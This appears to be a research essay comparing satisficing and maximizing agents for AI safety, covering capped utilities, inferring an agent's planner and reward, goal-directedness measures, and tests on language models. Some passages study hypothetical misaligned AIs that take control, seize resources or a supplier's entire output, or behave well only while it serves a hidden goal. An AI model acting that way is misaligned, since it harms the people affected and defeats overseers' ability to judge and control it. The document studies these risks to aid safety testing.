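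Telling apart two agents that have chosen alike can matter for safety, because they may later choose differently. Caplin and Dean discuss an objection from the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argue that if two models predict the same choices, economists have no interest in telling them apart. For safety, the objection would be sound if the agents were certain to keep choosing alike, but Dean's lecture gives a case in which they would not.

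Dean's maximizer looks like a satisficer because it does best to use a threshold, as does Simon's house seller who wants the highest expected price. It knows how the options' values are distributed and loses a fixed amount of value each time it examines one, so it stops once it finds a value above u*, the threshold at which the expected gain from examining one more option equals that loss. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gain is (1 − u*)²/2, so a loss of 0.02 per option gives a threshold of 0.8. If better hardware makes the loss 100 times smaller, the maximizer's threshold rises to 0.98, while a satisficer with a fixed threshold stays at 0.8. The derivation assumes, among other things, that the agent learns nothing about the distribution as it searches.

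### Assumptions about an AI agent's search

Anyone applying these tests to an AI agent must first justify the assumption about search, because a wrong assumption can give a wrong answer without any warning. The purchasing agent always examines P before Q, which violates full support, yet its choices satisfy both axioms. Q is also acceptable, but an observer who assumed full support would conclude that only P is, because P is the only plan the agent takes from every menu that includes it.

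The tester could shuffle the plans before each trial, but this changes the search order only if the agent examines plans in the order it receives them. Rubinstein and Salant note that a list may also be "virtual", with options coming to mind in an order that nobody else sees. An agent that sorts its inputs or generates its own plans has such a list. Evidence about the program could show how the agent searches, but that is process evidence rather than behavioral data.

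Randomness in the agent's output causes a different problem. If an agent has some chance, however small, of choosing any option on any menu, it automatically satisfies both axioms, and the test classes every option as acceptable. A language model that samples its answers could easily behave this way.

The threshold may also change, as Simon expected. Caplin and colleagues found that people's thresholds rose with the number of options. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021), which treats search and satisficing as a special case, shows that one of the model's testable restrictions can fail if the threshold or the search order depends on the menu.

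Full support is also undesirable in a mild agent. Plan R, which buys up the national stock, is above the threshold, so a satisficer with full support will sometimes examine it first and take it. A safety engineer would want a satisficer that always examines modest plans first. But that agent has a fixed search order, so its choices from menus match those of a maximizer with a strict ranking.

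## Threshold satisficers and maximizers of capped utility

A capped utility stops rising, or nearly stops, above some level. The flat-top maximizer that matched a satisficer's choices from menus had a capped utility, since it valued all its best options equally. Capped utilities are a natural way to describe an agent that wants enough of something rather than as much as possible, and some safety proposals rely on them. They can reproduce a satisficer's choices when the agent knows each option's outcome. Under uncertainty, it matters whether the cap applies to the value of each outcome or to the value of a whole gamble.

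### Three ways to cap a utility

Let u be an option's value before any cap, and let c be the level that counts as enough. One capped utility is min(u, c), which rises with u up to c and then stays constant. Another is a step function, which is 1 if u is at least c and 0 otherwise. A third is a smooth saturating curve such as 1 − e^(−u/k), which rises toward 1 ever more slowly, with k setting how quickly it levels off.

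The table applies the three utilities to Simon's house seller, whose threshold is $15,000. Dividing the first utility by $15,000 makes all three run from 0 to 1. The value of k is $5,000.

| Price | min(price, $15,000) | Step at $15,000 | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.865 |
| $14,000 | 0.933 | 0 | 0.939 |
| $16,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.959 |
| $25,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |

Suppose the seller has several firm offers, so nothing is uncertain. A satisficer takes the first offer it reads that reaches $15,000. Under either of the first two utilities, $16,000 and $25,000 are equally good, so a maximizer makes the same choice if it breaks ties in reading order. The two utilities differ when every offer is below $15,000. With offers of $10,000 and $14,000, a maximizer of min(price, $15,000) takes $14,000, as does a satisficer that falls back on the best available offer. The step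 utility gives both offers 0, so the tie-breaking rule determines the choice, as in Rubinstein and Salant's model of choice from lists.

The saturating curve assigns a higher utility to every higher offer, so its maximizer always takes the highest firm offer, just as it would without a cap. It prefers $25,000 to $16,000 by only 0.034, so if holding out for $25,000 lowers utility by 0.035, it takes $16,000. But with the same reduction, it would also take $14,000 instead of holding out for $16,000, which the satisficer would not do. Simon suggested that a step function could approximate a utility with sharply diminishing returns, but the approximation is good only if the curve flattens abruptly near the threshold.

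### A rival for the purchasing agent

The purchasing agent examines plans in the order W, P, Q and takes the first with at least a 0.95 probability of success. The alternative is a maximizer whose utility for parts is a step function, with a value of 1 for a delivery of at least 100 parts and 0 for anything less. It subtracts the cost of the plan from this value. W and P cost nothing, while Q costs 0.05, perhaps because it needs an express courier.

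| Plan | Probability of success | Cost | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| P | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Q | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

The rival takes P whenever P is available, and takes Q from the menu of W and Q. It therefore makes the same choices as the satisficer on every menu drawn from W, P and Q. Unlike the flat-top maximizer, the rival has no ties to break. It examines all the plans and takes the one with the highest score.

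Q ranks below P and above W at any cost between 0.02 and 0.39, not only at 0.05. Even an observer who knew that the agent was a maximizer of this kind could therefore learn only that the cost lies in this range. The rival's choice of P over Q looks like restraint, but offering both agents another plan with a high chance of success and a low enough cost could tell them apart.

A maximizer whose utility stops rising at a success probability of 0.95 also makes these choices. It caps the average over outcomes, which here is the probability of success, whereas the rival caps the value of each outcome before averaging.

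### Maximizing the chance of meeting a target

An agent that aims for a target sounds like a satisficer, but a maximizer can also aim for a target. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, show that expected utility can be read as the probability of doing at least as well as an uncertain target. In the simplest case, a gamble X has finitely many possible outcomes x, and a utility function U gives better outcomes higher values, scaled to run from 0 to 1. U then has the form of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x. Let T be a random target with this distribution, so that U(x) = P(T ≤ x), and let T be independent of X. Then:

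P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) P(T ≤ x | X = x)

= Σ P(X = x) P(T ≤ x)

= Σ P(X = x) U(x) = E[U(X)]

The first line adds up the probabilities of meeting the target with each outcome. The second follows from independence, and the third from the definition of T. The probability of meeting the target therefore equals expected utility for every gamble, so an agent that maximizes one also maximizes the other.

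Each capped utility in the house example corresponds to a different target. For the step, the target is known to be $15,000. For min(price, $15,000), the target is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $15,000. A sure sale at $9,000 then has a 0.6 chance of meeting the target, and an even gamble between $6,000 and $15,000 has a 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 chance. These probabilities are also the expected utilities of the two options. For the saturating curve, the target follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $5,000, so low targets are more likely than high ones. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer this as an explanation of risk aversion, in which the agent prefers a safe, modest result because it thinks that will probably be enough.

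In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) extend the result to Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which the probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs. They conclude that nobody can tell whether an agent that obeys Savage's axioms is maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target.

Both descriptions are of a maximizer. Bordley and LiCalzi keep what they call the optimizing principle, and contrast it with Simon's rule of taking the first action that meets a target. One seller who aims for $15,000 might accept the first offer that meets the target, while another with the same target might spend months raising the chance of such an offer from 99% to 99.9%. The theorem restates the second seller's behavior in terms of utility, but it does not show that the first seller is maximizing anything.

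The equivalence also requires the target to be independent of the gamble. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor whose target depends on inflation. Suppose inflation is high or low with equal probability, and the investor needs a return of 8% when it is high and 4% when it is low. One portfolio returns 6% under low inflation and nothing under high inflation, while a second does the reverse. The first meets the target half the time and the second never does. Yet both return 6% half the time and nothing otherwise, so any utility function that depends only on the return must rank them equally. Adjusting returns for inflation may solve the problem.

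A target that adapts to the options, as Simon's aspirations do, can also break independence. Bordley and LiCalzi identify a harmless case, in which the target moves part of the way toward the result the agent is judging. If the original target is $10,000 and the offer is $14,000, moving the target halfway raises it to $12,000, which the offer still meets. Likewise, an offer below the original target stays below the adjusted one. But Castagnoli and Li Calzi point out that, in general, an agent whose target depends on the gamble no longer maximizes expected utility.

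### Why a cap does not make an agent mild

Simon describes one case in which a cap does end the search. If pay-offs are 1 or 0 and the agent finds an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, more information cannot improve its choice. But an agent in the real world can rarely be certain of success, and any increase in the probability of success raises its expected utility.

The AI that must paint one car pink is in this position, since a second pink car adds no utility, but a slightly higher chance that the first one is pink still raises expected utility. The Arbital wiki page *Mild optimization*, which gives this example, says that if for every plan there is a better one that uses one more erg (a tiny unit of energy), the AI will use up all the energy in the universe.

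Stuart Armstrong makes a similar point about paperclips in the forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. An agent with a bounded utility has no reason to make endless paperclips, but it may "obsessively count" the ones it has. Suppose having enough paperclips gives the agent a utility of 1, it is 90% sure that it has enough, and each recount that finds no error removes nine-tenths of its remaining doubt. The first recount raises its confidence by 0.09, the second by 0.009 and the third by 0.0009. The agent never has a reason to stop unless recounting lowers its utility. If each recount lowers it by 0.001, the agent stops after two.

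In this example the cost, not the cap, ends the search. The same is true of the purchasing agent's rival, which would choose Q over P if Q cost less than 0.02. A designer who relies on costs to keep a maximizer mild must therefore include in those costs everything the agent might use up or damage. This again raises Russell's worry about variables that the objective leaves out.

Armstrong's own satisficer has its threshold on expected utility instead. If it values each paperclip at 1 and has a threshold of 9, it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, and it doesn't recount them. A commenter on the post illustrated the drawback with a gamble that has a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips. The expected number is 10, which is above the threshold, so the satisficer can accept the gamble even though it will almost certainly get nothing. An agent that caps each outcome at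 9 paperclips before averaging values the gamble at only 9 × 10^−100 and would much prefer to make 9 paperclips, but it can keep checking its count.

Capping some of an agent's goals may not help if it has others. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI will want all the remaining resources in the universe if it has even one goal that never satiates, or one that it can never be certain it has achieved.

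### Saturating utilities as a safety measure

Some researchers nevertheless want to give AIs a saturating utility function, because an agent that cares less about very large gains may be easier to bargain with. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs toward the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. With α = 0.01, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. Utility never exceeds 1, so the chance at the universe is worth at most 0.5. The chance of $394 is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), slightly more than 0.5. Humans could therefore pay a misaligned AI a small amount to cooperate instead of rebelling.

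This AI is still a maximizer, so whether the deal works depends on the AI's probability estimates. If it thinks that a rebellion has a 99% chance of success but that humans have only a 98% chance of honoring the deal, no payment is large enough, because even an infinite one would have an expected utility of only 0.98, compared with 0.99 for rebelling. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be this confident, but expects earlier ones to be less sure of winning. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly concludes that satisfying the AI preferences that require few resources may help for now, but that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control.

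A curve that flattens sooner is not always safer. An AI with a much higher α would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α = 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of 0.094 and cooperating has one of about 0.5, so the AI cooperates.

It's hard to tell from an AI's choices whether it has such a curve. Forethought also considers an AI with α = 0.000001, which is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 50% chance of $2,001. On bets of this size it looks almost risk-neutral, as if its utility had no cap. Yet in the rebellion example it would cooperate for about $3.94 million. A test with small prizes would miss the part of the curve that matters for safety.

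Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered language models a choice between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the sure payment equivalent to the gamble was within half a token of 10, the gamble's expected value. But an agent that maximizes min(tokens, c), for any cap c of at least 20, is also risk-neutral on all of these choices. Mikaelson and colleagues also caution that someone who takes a small sure payment may dislike risk or may have no use for more money, and they did not try to separate the two explanations.

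In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues trained four language models toward the curve with α = 0.01. An agent with this utility values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. One test item gives the model a bank balance of $70,000 and a choice between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, and the second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. Both otherwise lose the $70,000. The target curve favors the first gamble, but so does a step utility that is 1 if the AI avoids the loss and 0 if it doesn't, so choosing that gamble cannot show which of the two utilities the model has.

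Dhoot and colleagues also tested gambles near the curve's point of indifference, which are more informative. On the main benchmark, both Gemma models learned to choose the risk-averse option about as often as copies that had the instructions in their prompt, while the two Qwen models improved much less. But the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble near the point of indifference, so it had learned to avoid risk without learning the intended curve.

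### Where the equivalence fails

Choices between gambles can sometimes show that an agent is not maximizing expected utility. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that preferences over lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) maximize the expected value of some utility function over outcomes if and only if they satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. A single violation of independence therefore rules out every such utility function. Independence implies that two equally good lotteries remain equally good after each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery.

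If a satisficer accepts any lottery with an expected utility of at least 0.5, and outcomes A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, then it accepts both A and B. It also accepts an even chance of A or C, which has an expected utility of 0.5, but rejects an even chance of B or C, which has an expected utility of only 0.25.

For a maximizer to accept the same lotteries, all the acceptable ones must tie for first place, because the satisficer will take whichever of them it examines first. Suppose a utility function v over outcomes achieved this. A and B are both acceptable, so v(A) = v(B). But then:

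½v(A) + ½v(C) = ½v(B) + ½v(C)

The two mixtures must therefore tie as well, but the satisficer accepts only the first. No utility function over outcomes can represent its acceptances in this way. Combining the original values of 1, 0.5 and 0 with a threshold does describe its acceptances, but as those of a satisficer.

The satisficer can still be described as maximizing a score assigned to whole lotteries. Let the score be the lottery's expected utility or 0.5, whichever is lower. A, B and the mixture of A and C then all score 0.5, while the mixture of B and C scores 0.25. An agent that maximizes this score and breaks ties in the satisficer's search order makes the same choice as the satisficer whenever an acceptable lottery is available. Castagnoli and Li Calzi note that any complete, transitive and continuous preferences can be represented by a score on whole lotteries, even if they violate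 independence.

Scores on lotteries are easy to confuse with utilities over outcomes. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader proposed a utility function that equals the expected number of paperclips up to 9 and then stays at 9. Armstrong replied that this was just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It is a maximizer, but it caps the expected number of paperclips rather than the number in each outcome, so in general no bounded utility function over outcomes reproduces its preferences.

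An observer who sees only one choice from each menu may also miss the violation. Suppose the satisficer examines B before A. It takes B from the menu of A and B, but takes the mixture with A when offered the two mixtures. A utility function that values A and B equally explains both choices, because the agent is then indifferent between the options in each menu and may take either. If the satisficer examines A first, the original values of 1, 0.5 and 0 explain its choices without any ties.

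Repeating the choices can help reveal indifference. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which people made 75 decisions over five rounds. When each person's choices were merged in a way that allowed for indifference, 37% of the subjects violated independence. A violation is evidence against expected-utility maximization but doesn't show that someone is a satisficer, because people can violate independence for other reasons.

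A tester could use the same idea to distinguish the purchasing agent from its rival. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a strike will cancel the order, whichever plan the agent chooses, and that a canceled order costs nothing. The probability of success falls to 0.941 for P and 0.960 for Q. Only Q now reaches the threshold, so the satisficer switches from P to Q. The rival's scores fall to 0.941 for P and 0.912 for Q, so it stays with P. If the agent switches, the tester can rule out this rival. But a maximizer that caps the probability of success at 0.95 and breaks ties in the order W, P, Q would also switch, after comparing every plan on the menu.

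## Separating an agent's goal from its way of deciding

Mildness depends mostly on an agent's planner, the procedure that turns its reward function into a policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers usually assume a planner and infer the reward. A tester who wants to certify mildness has to infer the planner, often without being sure of the reward.

### A policy as a planner applied to a reward

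Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for an AI that tries to learn what people want by watching them. In their notation, a planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows how the environment works and what the agent's policy is in every state, so watching the agent for longer cannot help.

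Even this observer learns nothing about the reward. For any policy π, we can define a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives, so every reward function fits every policy. Observing the agent in more environments can narrow down the reward if the agent is known to be optimal, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a planner can ignore its reward in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π. The first combines this indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the indicator reward, which gives 1 for the actions π takes and 0 for the rest. The third combines an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the indicator reward.

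The table applies these pairs to the purchasing agent's choice of P from the menu of P and Q. It also includes the satisficer as its designer would describe it, a maximizer with a capped reward, and a "negated" satisficer, which reverses the sign of its reward before satisficing.

| Planner | Reward for P | Reward for Q | Why the agent takes P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing, threshold 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | P comes first and passes |
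| Maximizing, reward capped at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | P and Q tie, and P comes first |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | The planner returns this policy for any reward |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | P has the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | P has the lower reward |
| Negated satisficing | −0.97 | −0.99 | With the signs reversed, P comes first and passes |

All six pairs also produce the same choices from every other menu that W, P and Q can form, so the planner affects behavior only once something changes. If the company gives the agent a new goal, the indifferent planner behaves as before, the greedy planner looks for whatever scores highest on the new goal, and the satisficing planner takes the first plan that is good enough.

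### Can simplicity pick out the right pair?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot exclude the degenerate pairs by preferring simpler explanations, because these pairs, though they look contrived, are among the simplest of all. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

Suppose the simplest pair that fits the policy π has a program of length K. Running that pair's planner on its reward produces π, and a few more instructions turn π into a degenerate pair, for example "ignore the reward and follow π" or "give 1 for π's action and 0 for any other, then take the highest". If those instructions have length at most c, these degenerate pairs have programs no longer than K + c. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few instructions, so for any pair that fits π,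 another with the opposite reward fits it too and is about equally simple. An observer who relies on simplicity therefore cannot tell whether the purchasing agent wants its orders to succeed, or wants them to fail and consistently acts against that goal.

These results show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, but not that the intended pair is far from it. The second claim is a conjecture, supported only by informal arguments about humans. A reasonable account of human planning would have to quantify every bias, including why irrelevant digits from a social security number seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple recipe for extracting a person's goals from their behavior. These arguments are weak for the purchasing agent, whose intended pair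 consists of a threshold, a search order and three probabilities. That pair may well be near the minimum too, along with the degenerate pairs.

The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the intended pair is the single character "0" and all other pairs have very long programs. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions are short, but they acknowledge that how to define "reasonable" is a long-standing open question. The complexities of an object in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The theorem is therefore conditional on the choice of language, but a tester who chooses a language because it makes the intended pair short is in effect assuming the answer.

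One could count running time as well as length. The greedy planner with the indicator reward is slow because it recomputes π's action for each action it compares, but the indifferent planner takes no longer than π. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that a greedy planner can avoid the delay if it can read the reward function's code, since it can then recognize an indicator reward and run π directly.

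Simplicity does not separate a satisficer from a maximizer with a capped reward either. The satisficer's rule is "take the first plan that reaches 0.95, or the best plan if none does". The maximizer's rule is "cap each plan's probability at 0.95 and take the highest, or the first of the highest if there is a tie". The rules are about the same length, and a short program could convert one into the other. They can also take the same time to run. No plan can score above the cap, so the maximizer can stop at the first plan that reaches it, having examined the same plans as the satisficer.

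### How well a goal predicts behavior

Other researchers ask how useful it is to describe an agent as having a goal, rather than which planner and reward it really has. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. A device responds to its inputs according to some table of responses, while an agent pursues a goal and acts optimally at each step except for occasional errors. The observer starts with even odds and updates them using Bayes' rule. In a small grid containing four colored balloons, a system that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device. The odds were about 940 to 1 that a system that went straight to the magenta balloon was an agent. A system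 that moved at random for 100 steps fitted both descriptions badly, but had a 92% probability of being a device.

Another system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The calculation still classified it as an agent, because simple reactions were even less likely to have led it there. But every agent in the model is a maximizer that makes random errors. A satisficer that accepts any route under 70 steps could have taken this path, and the model would have treated its extra steps as random errors. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) extends this line of work to more complex environments and also uses the policy's internals.

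The observer could add satisficers to the list of hypotheses, but this would not separate them from maximizers that act in the same way. If a satisficer S and a maximizer M give every possible record D the same probability, Bayes' rule reduces to:

P(S | D) / P(M | D) = P(S) / P(M)

No amount of evidence changes the observer's initial odds. A high probability that a system is an agent also doesn't imply that it searches for good actions. Orseau and colleagues point out that the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, plays at a high level without any search, yet "it wants to win" is by far the simplest description of it.

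Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a measure based on description length. Roughly, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some goal, every policy that does at least as well takes at least g more bits to describe than the goal and the accompanying beliefs do. A strong Go policy would score highly if winning is easy to define but every strong policy is complicated. The indicator reward gives a score of about zero, because describing it takes roughly as many bits as describing the policy. The measure therefore handles contrived goals well, but the purchasing agent's policy is so short that it must score low, whichever planner produced it.

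The forum post *Goals and short descriptions* similarly links goal-directedness to policies that can be described briefly, unlike a table that lists an arbitrary action for every situation. Brevity is not enough, though, because "always turn left" is a very short policy with no obvious goal.

### A maximum-entropy measure

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It models a goal-directed agent as choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β sets how strongly utility influences the choice. MEG is the average log probability that this model assigns to the agent's actions, with the best-fitting β, minus the average log probability from guessing uniformly at random. For a mouse that chooses between two directions and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model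 averages −0.50 and guessing averages −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

A mouse that always goes away from it also gets the maximum score, because β can be negative. This is the ambiguity between opposite rewards that Armstrong and Mindermann described, although MacDermott and colleagues note that giving agents that do worse than chance a negative score would remove it. They also note that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its utility can depend on its own actions. They avoid this by letting the observer restrict utility to other variables, such as the states the agent reaches.

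To see how MEG treats a satisficer, suppose the purchasing agent is equally likely to face each of the four menus that give it a choice. It always behaves as before, but the observer may score the plans in different ways. In the table, each plan's score serves as its expected utility.

| Scores supplied by the observer | W | P | Q | MEG of the satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
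| Probability of success, capped at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Success minus cost, as for the rival maximizer | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The highest possible MEG score is 0.79. If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG uses whichever candidate gives the highest score, so the satisficer counts as a perfect maximizer of success minus cost. If the observer knows that the goal is the probability of success, the satisficer scores 0.38, while a maximizer that always picks the plan most likely to succeed scores 0.79. Knowing the goal therefore helps, but a maximizer that often makes mistakes can also score 0.38, so a middling score is not evidence of satisficing in particular.

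MacDermott and colleagues tested how MEG changes as a goal becomes easier to satisfy. In a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff, they widened the target region in four stages and measured the MEG of an optimal policy for each version. Measured against the true reward, MEG fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well when the target is larger. When the utility function was unknown, MEG hardly changed, going from 34.3 to 35.4. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares explained its behavior very well. A satisficer that always settles for the same acceptable option would likewise look as if it wanted that option in particular.

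Any score that depends only on the policy must be the same for a satisficer and a maximizer that follow the same policy. These measures can distinguish purposeful behavior from aimless behavior, as with the system that headed for a balloon and the one that ran in circles, but they can't distinguish between planners that make identical choices.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how an observer could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by some margin. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. Their example is close to the difference between achieving enough and achieving more than enough. But their conclusion seems too strong when a tester can state both goals exactly, because offering the agent a choice between a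 safe narrow win and a risky large one could distinguish the two goals.

### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. They first test a model on the parts of a task, then use simulations to estimate how well it would do on the whole task if it made full use of its abilities. Its goal-directedness is:

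(actual performance − random performance) / (full-ability performance − random performance)

Suppose random choices build a tower of 14 cm on average, and full use of the model's abilities would build one of 18 cm. If the model builds a tower of 17 cm, the model scores 0.75.

Experiments in spring 2025 tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models had to build towers from three to five blocks, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks. They could measure the blocks' heights as often as they liked, with an error of about 10% each time. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, remarked that it should probably measure them several times, and then built poorly matched towers. Telling a model to "really go for it"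 improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

This looks like satisficing and may be, but developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, as Everitt and colleagues point out. A maximizer that values its time would also stop measuring early. The early stop would come from the planner in the first case and from the reward in the second. Much stronger models have since replaced these eight, but the ambiguity doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

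A tester could make measuring quicker. Like Dean's maximizer, a model that weighs accuracy against time should then measure more, but a satisficer whose standard stays fixed should measure the same amount.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the actions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with optimal routes through grids of 7 to 15 squares per side. The model made more suboptimal moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

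They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, leaving the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

A planner–reward pair can explain the preference for keys in at least two ways. The model's reward may depend only on reaching the goal while its planner is easily distracted, or its planner may be good and its reward may include a small value for keys. When two routes are equally short, choosing either one adds no steps, so even a tiny value for keys, or a habit of breaking ties in favor of conspicuous objects, could produce the preference. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioral evaluation needs support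 from evidence about a model's internal representations. They warn that a model may fail because its ability is weak, and that a model with the wrong goal may behave well when doing so helps it achieve that goal.

### Assumptions that separate planner from reward

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. An observer who makes similar assumptions about the planner or the reward can learn more from behavior.

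A tester may be able to set an AI agent's goal and observe its choices under many rewards, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees the planner's behavior under only one. Suppose the tester assigns points to P and Q and tells the agent that 95 is enough. With 97 points for P and 99 for Q, a plain maximizer takes Q, while a satisficer that examines P first takes P. If the tester then lowers P to 90 points, the satisficer switches to Q, but an indifferent planner stays with P. An agent that takes P in the first test and Q in the second is therefore neither a plain maximizer nor indifferent, but it could still be a maximizer that caps the points at 95 and breaks ties in favor of P. The tests also depend on the agent adopting the points as its goal. If it has some other goal, the tester must again try to infer both the goal and the way of deciding from one policy.

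An agent's beliefs are also unknown. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI maximizes a utility the observer can measure and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed. They then ask what it will do in a different environment. In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects, and developers consider using the AI for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the AI could believe that one treatment is better for these patients by as much as 0.8, or that the other is better by as much as 0.4, and either belief fits its past behavior perfectly.

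Bellot and colleagues also give an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision in the new environment because the AI must consider it worse than another. This could be a useful safety guarantee, but it relies on the AI being a maximizer. A satisficer might take the worse decision if it is good enough, so a tester cannot use the guarantee until someone has established which planner the AI uses.

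The agent's algorithm may provide the missing information. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls a bet by Bob, who is acting confidently. She may want to win money and think she is ahead because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think he has the better hand because of how he is acting. The two goals are opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants to win money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behavior and calls when it is below one half, she wants to lose. Reading the program shows which goal she has only if its variables mean what their names suggest, which is harder to establish for a brain or a neural network than for a few lines of labeled code.

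## Agents that agree on every test and differ on options never offered

A tester who cannot read an agent's program must judge it by its choices, and those depend on which options someone thought to offer. A maximizer that scores each plan by its probability of success minus its cost makes the same choice as the purchasing agent from every menu of W, P and Q. Suppose the company deploys one of these two agents, and then a new plan, Z, becomes available, in which the agent takes control of the supplier's whole output. Z succeeds with probability 0.9999 and costs 0.02.

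The rival scores Z at 0.9999 − 0.02 = 0.9799, which is higher than P's 0.97, so it switches to Z. The purchasing agent examines Z last and still takes P. The two agents disagree on every menu that contains Z together with P or Q. No test on W, P and Q could have shown this, because Z's properties don't affect choices among those three plans.

Offering Z in a test would reveal what an agent does with it, but not how the agent decides. The table compares two satisficers with the rival, shown at two possible costs for Z. All three agents make the same choices from every menu of W, P and Q.

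| Agent | How it treats the menu of P and Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer that examines Z last | P passes, so it never reaches Z | P |
| Satisficer that examines Z first | Z passes, so it never reaches P | Z |
| Rival, if Z costs 0.02 | Z scores 0.9799 and P scores 0.97 | Z |
| Rival, if Z costs 0.05 | Z scores 0.9499 and P scores 0.97 | P |

### Extending a record to new menus

In *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, de Clippel and Rozen (2021) studied what an incomplete record of choices can show. They count a record as consistent with a theory only if it can be extended to choices from every possible menu, including menus the observer never saw, in a way the theory allows.

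One of their examples concerns an agent with limited attention, which overlooks some options and picks its favorite among the rest. Under this theory, removing an option that the agent overlooked never changes which options it considers. Suppose the agent makes these six choices:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| a, e | e |
| e, f | f |
| a, d, e | a |
| b, e, f | e |
| a, b, d | d |
| b, d, e | b |

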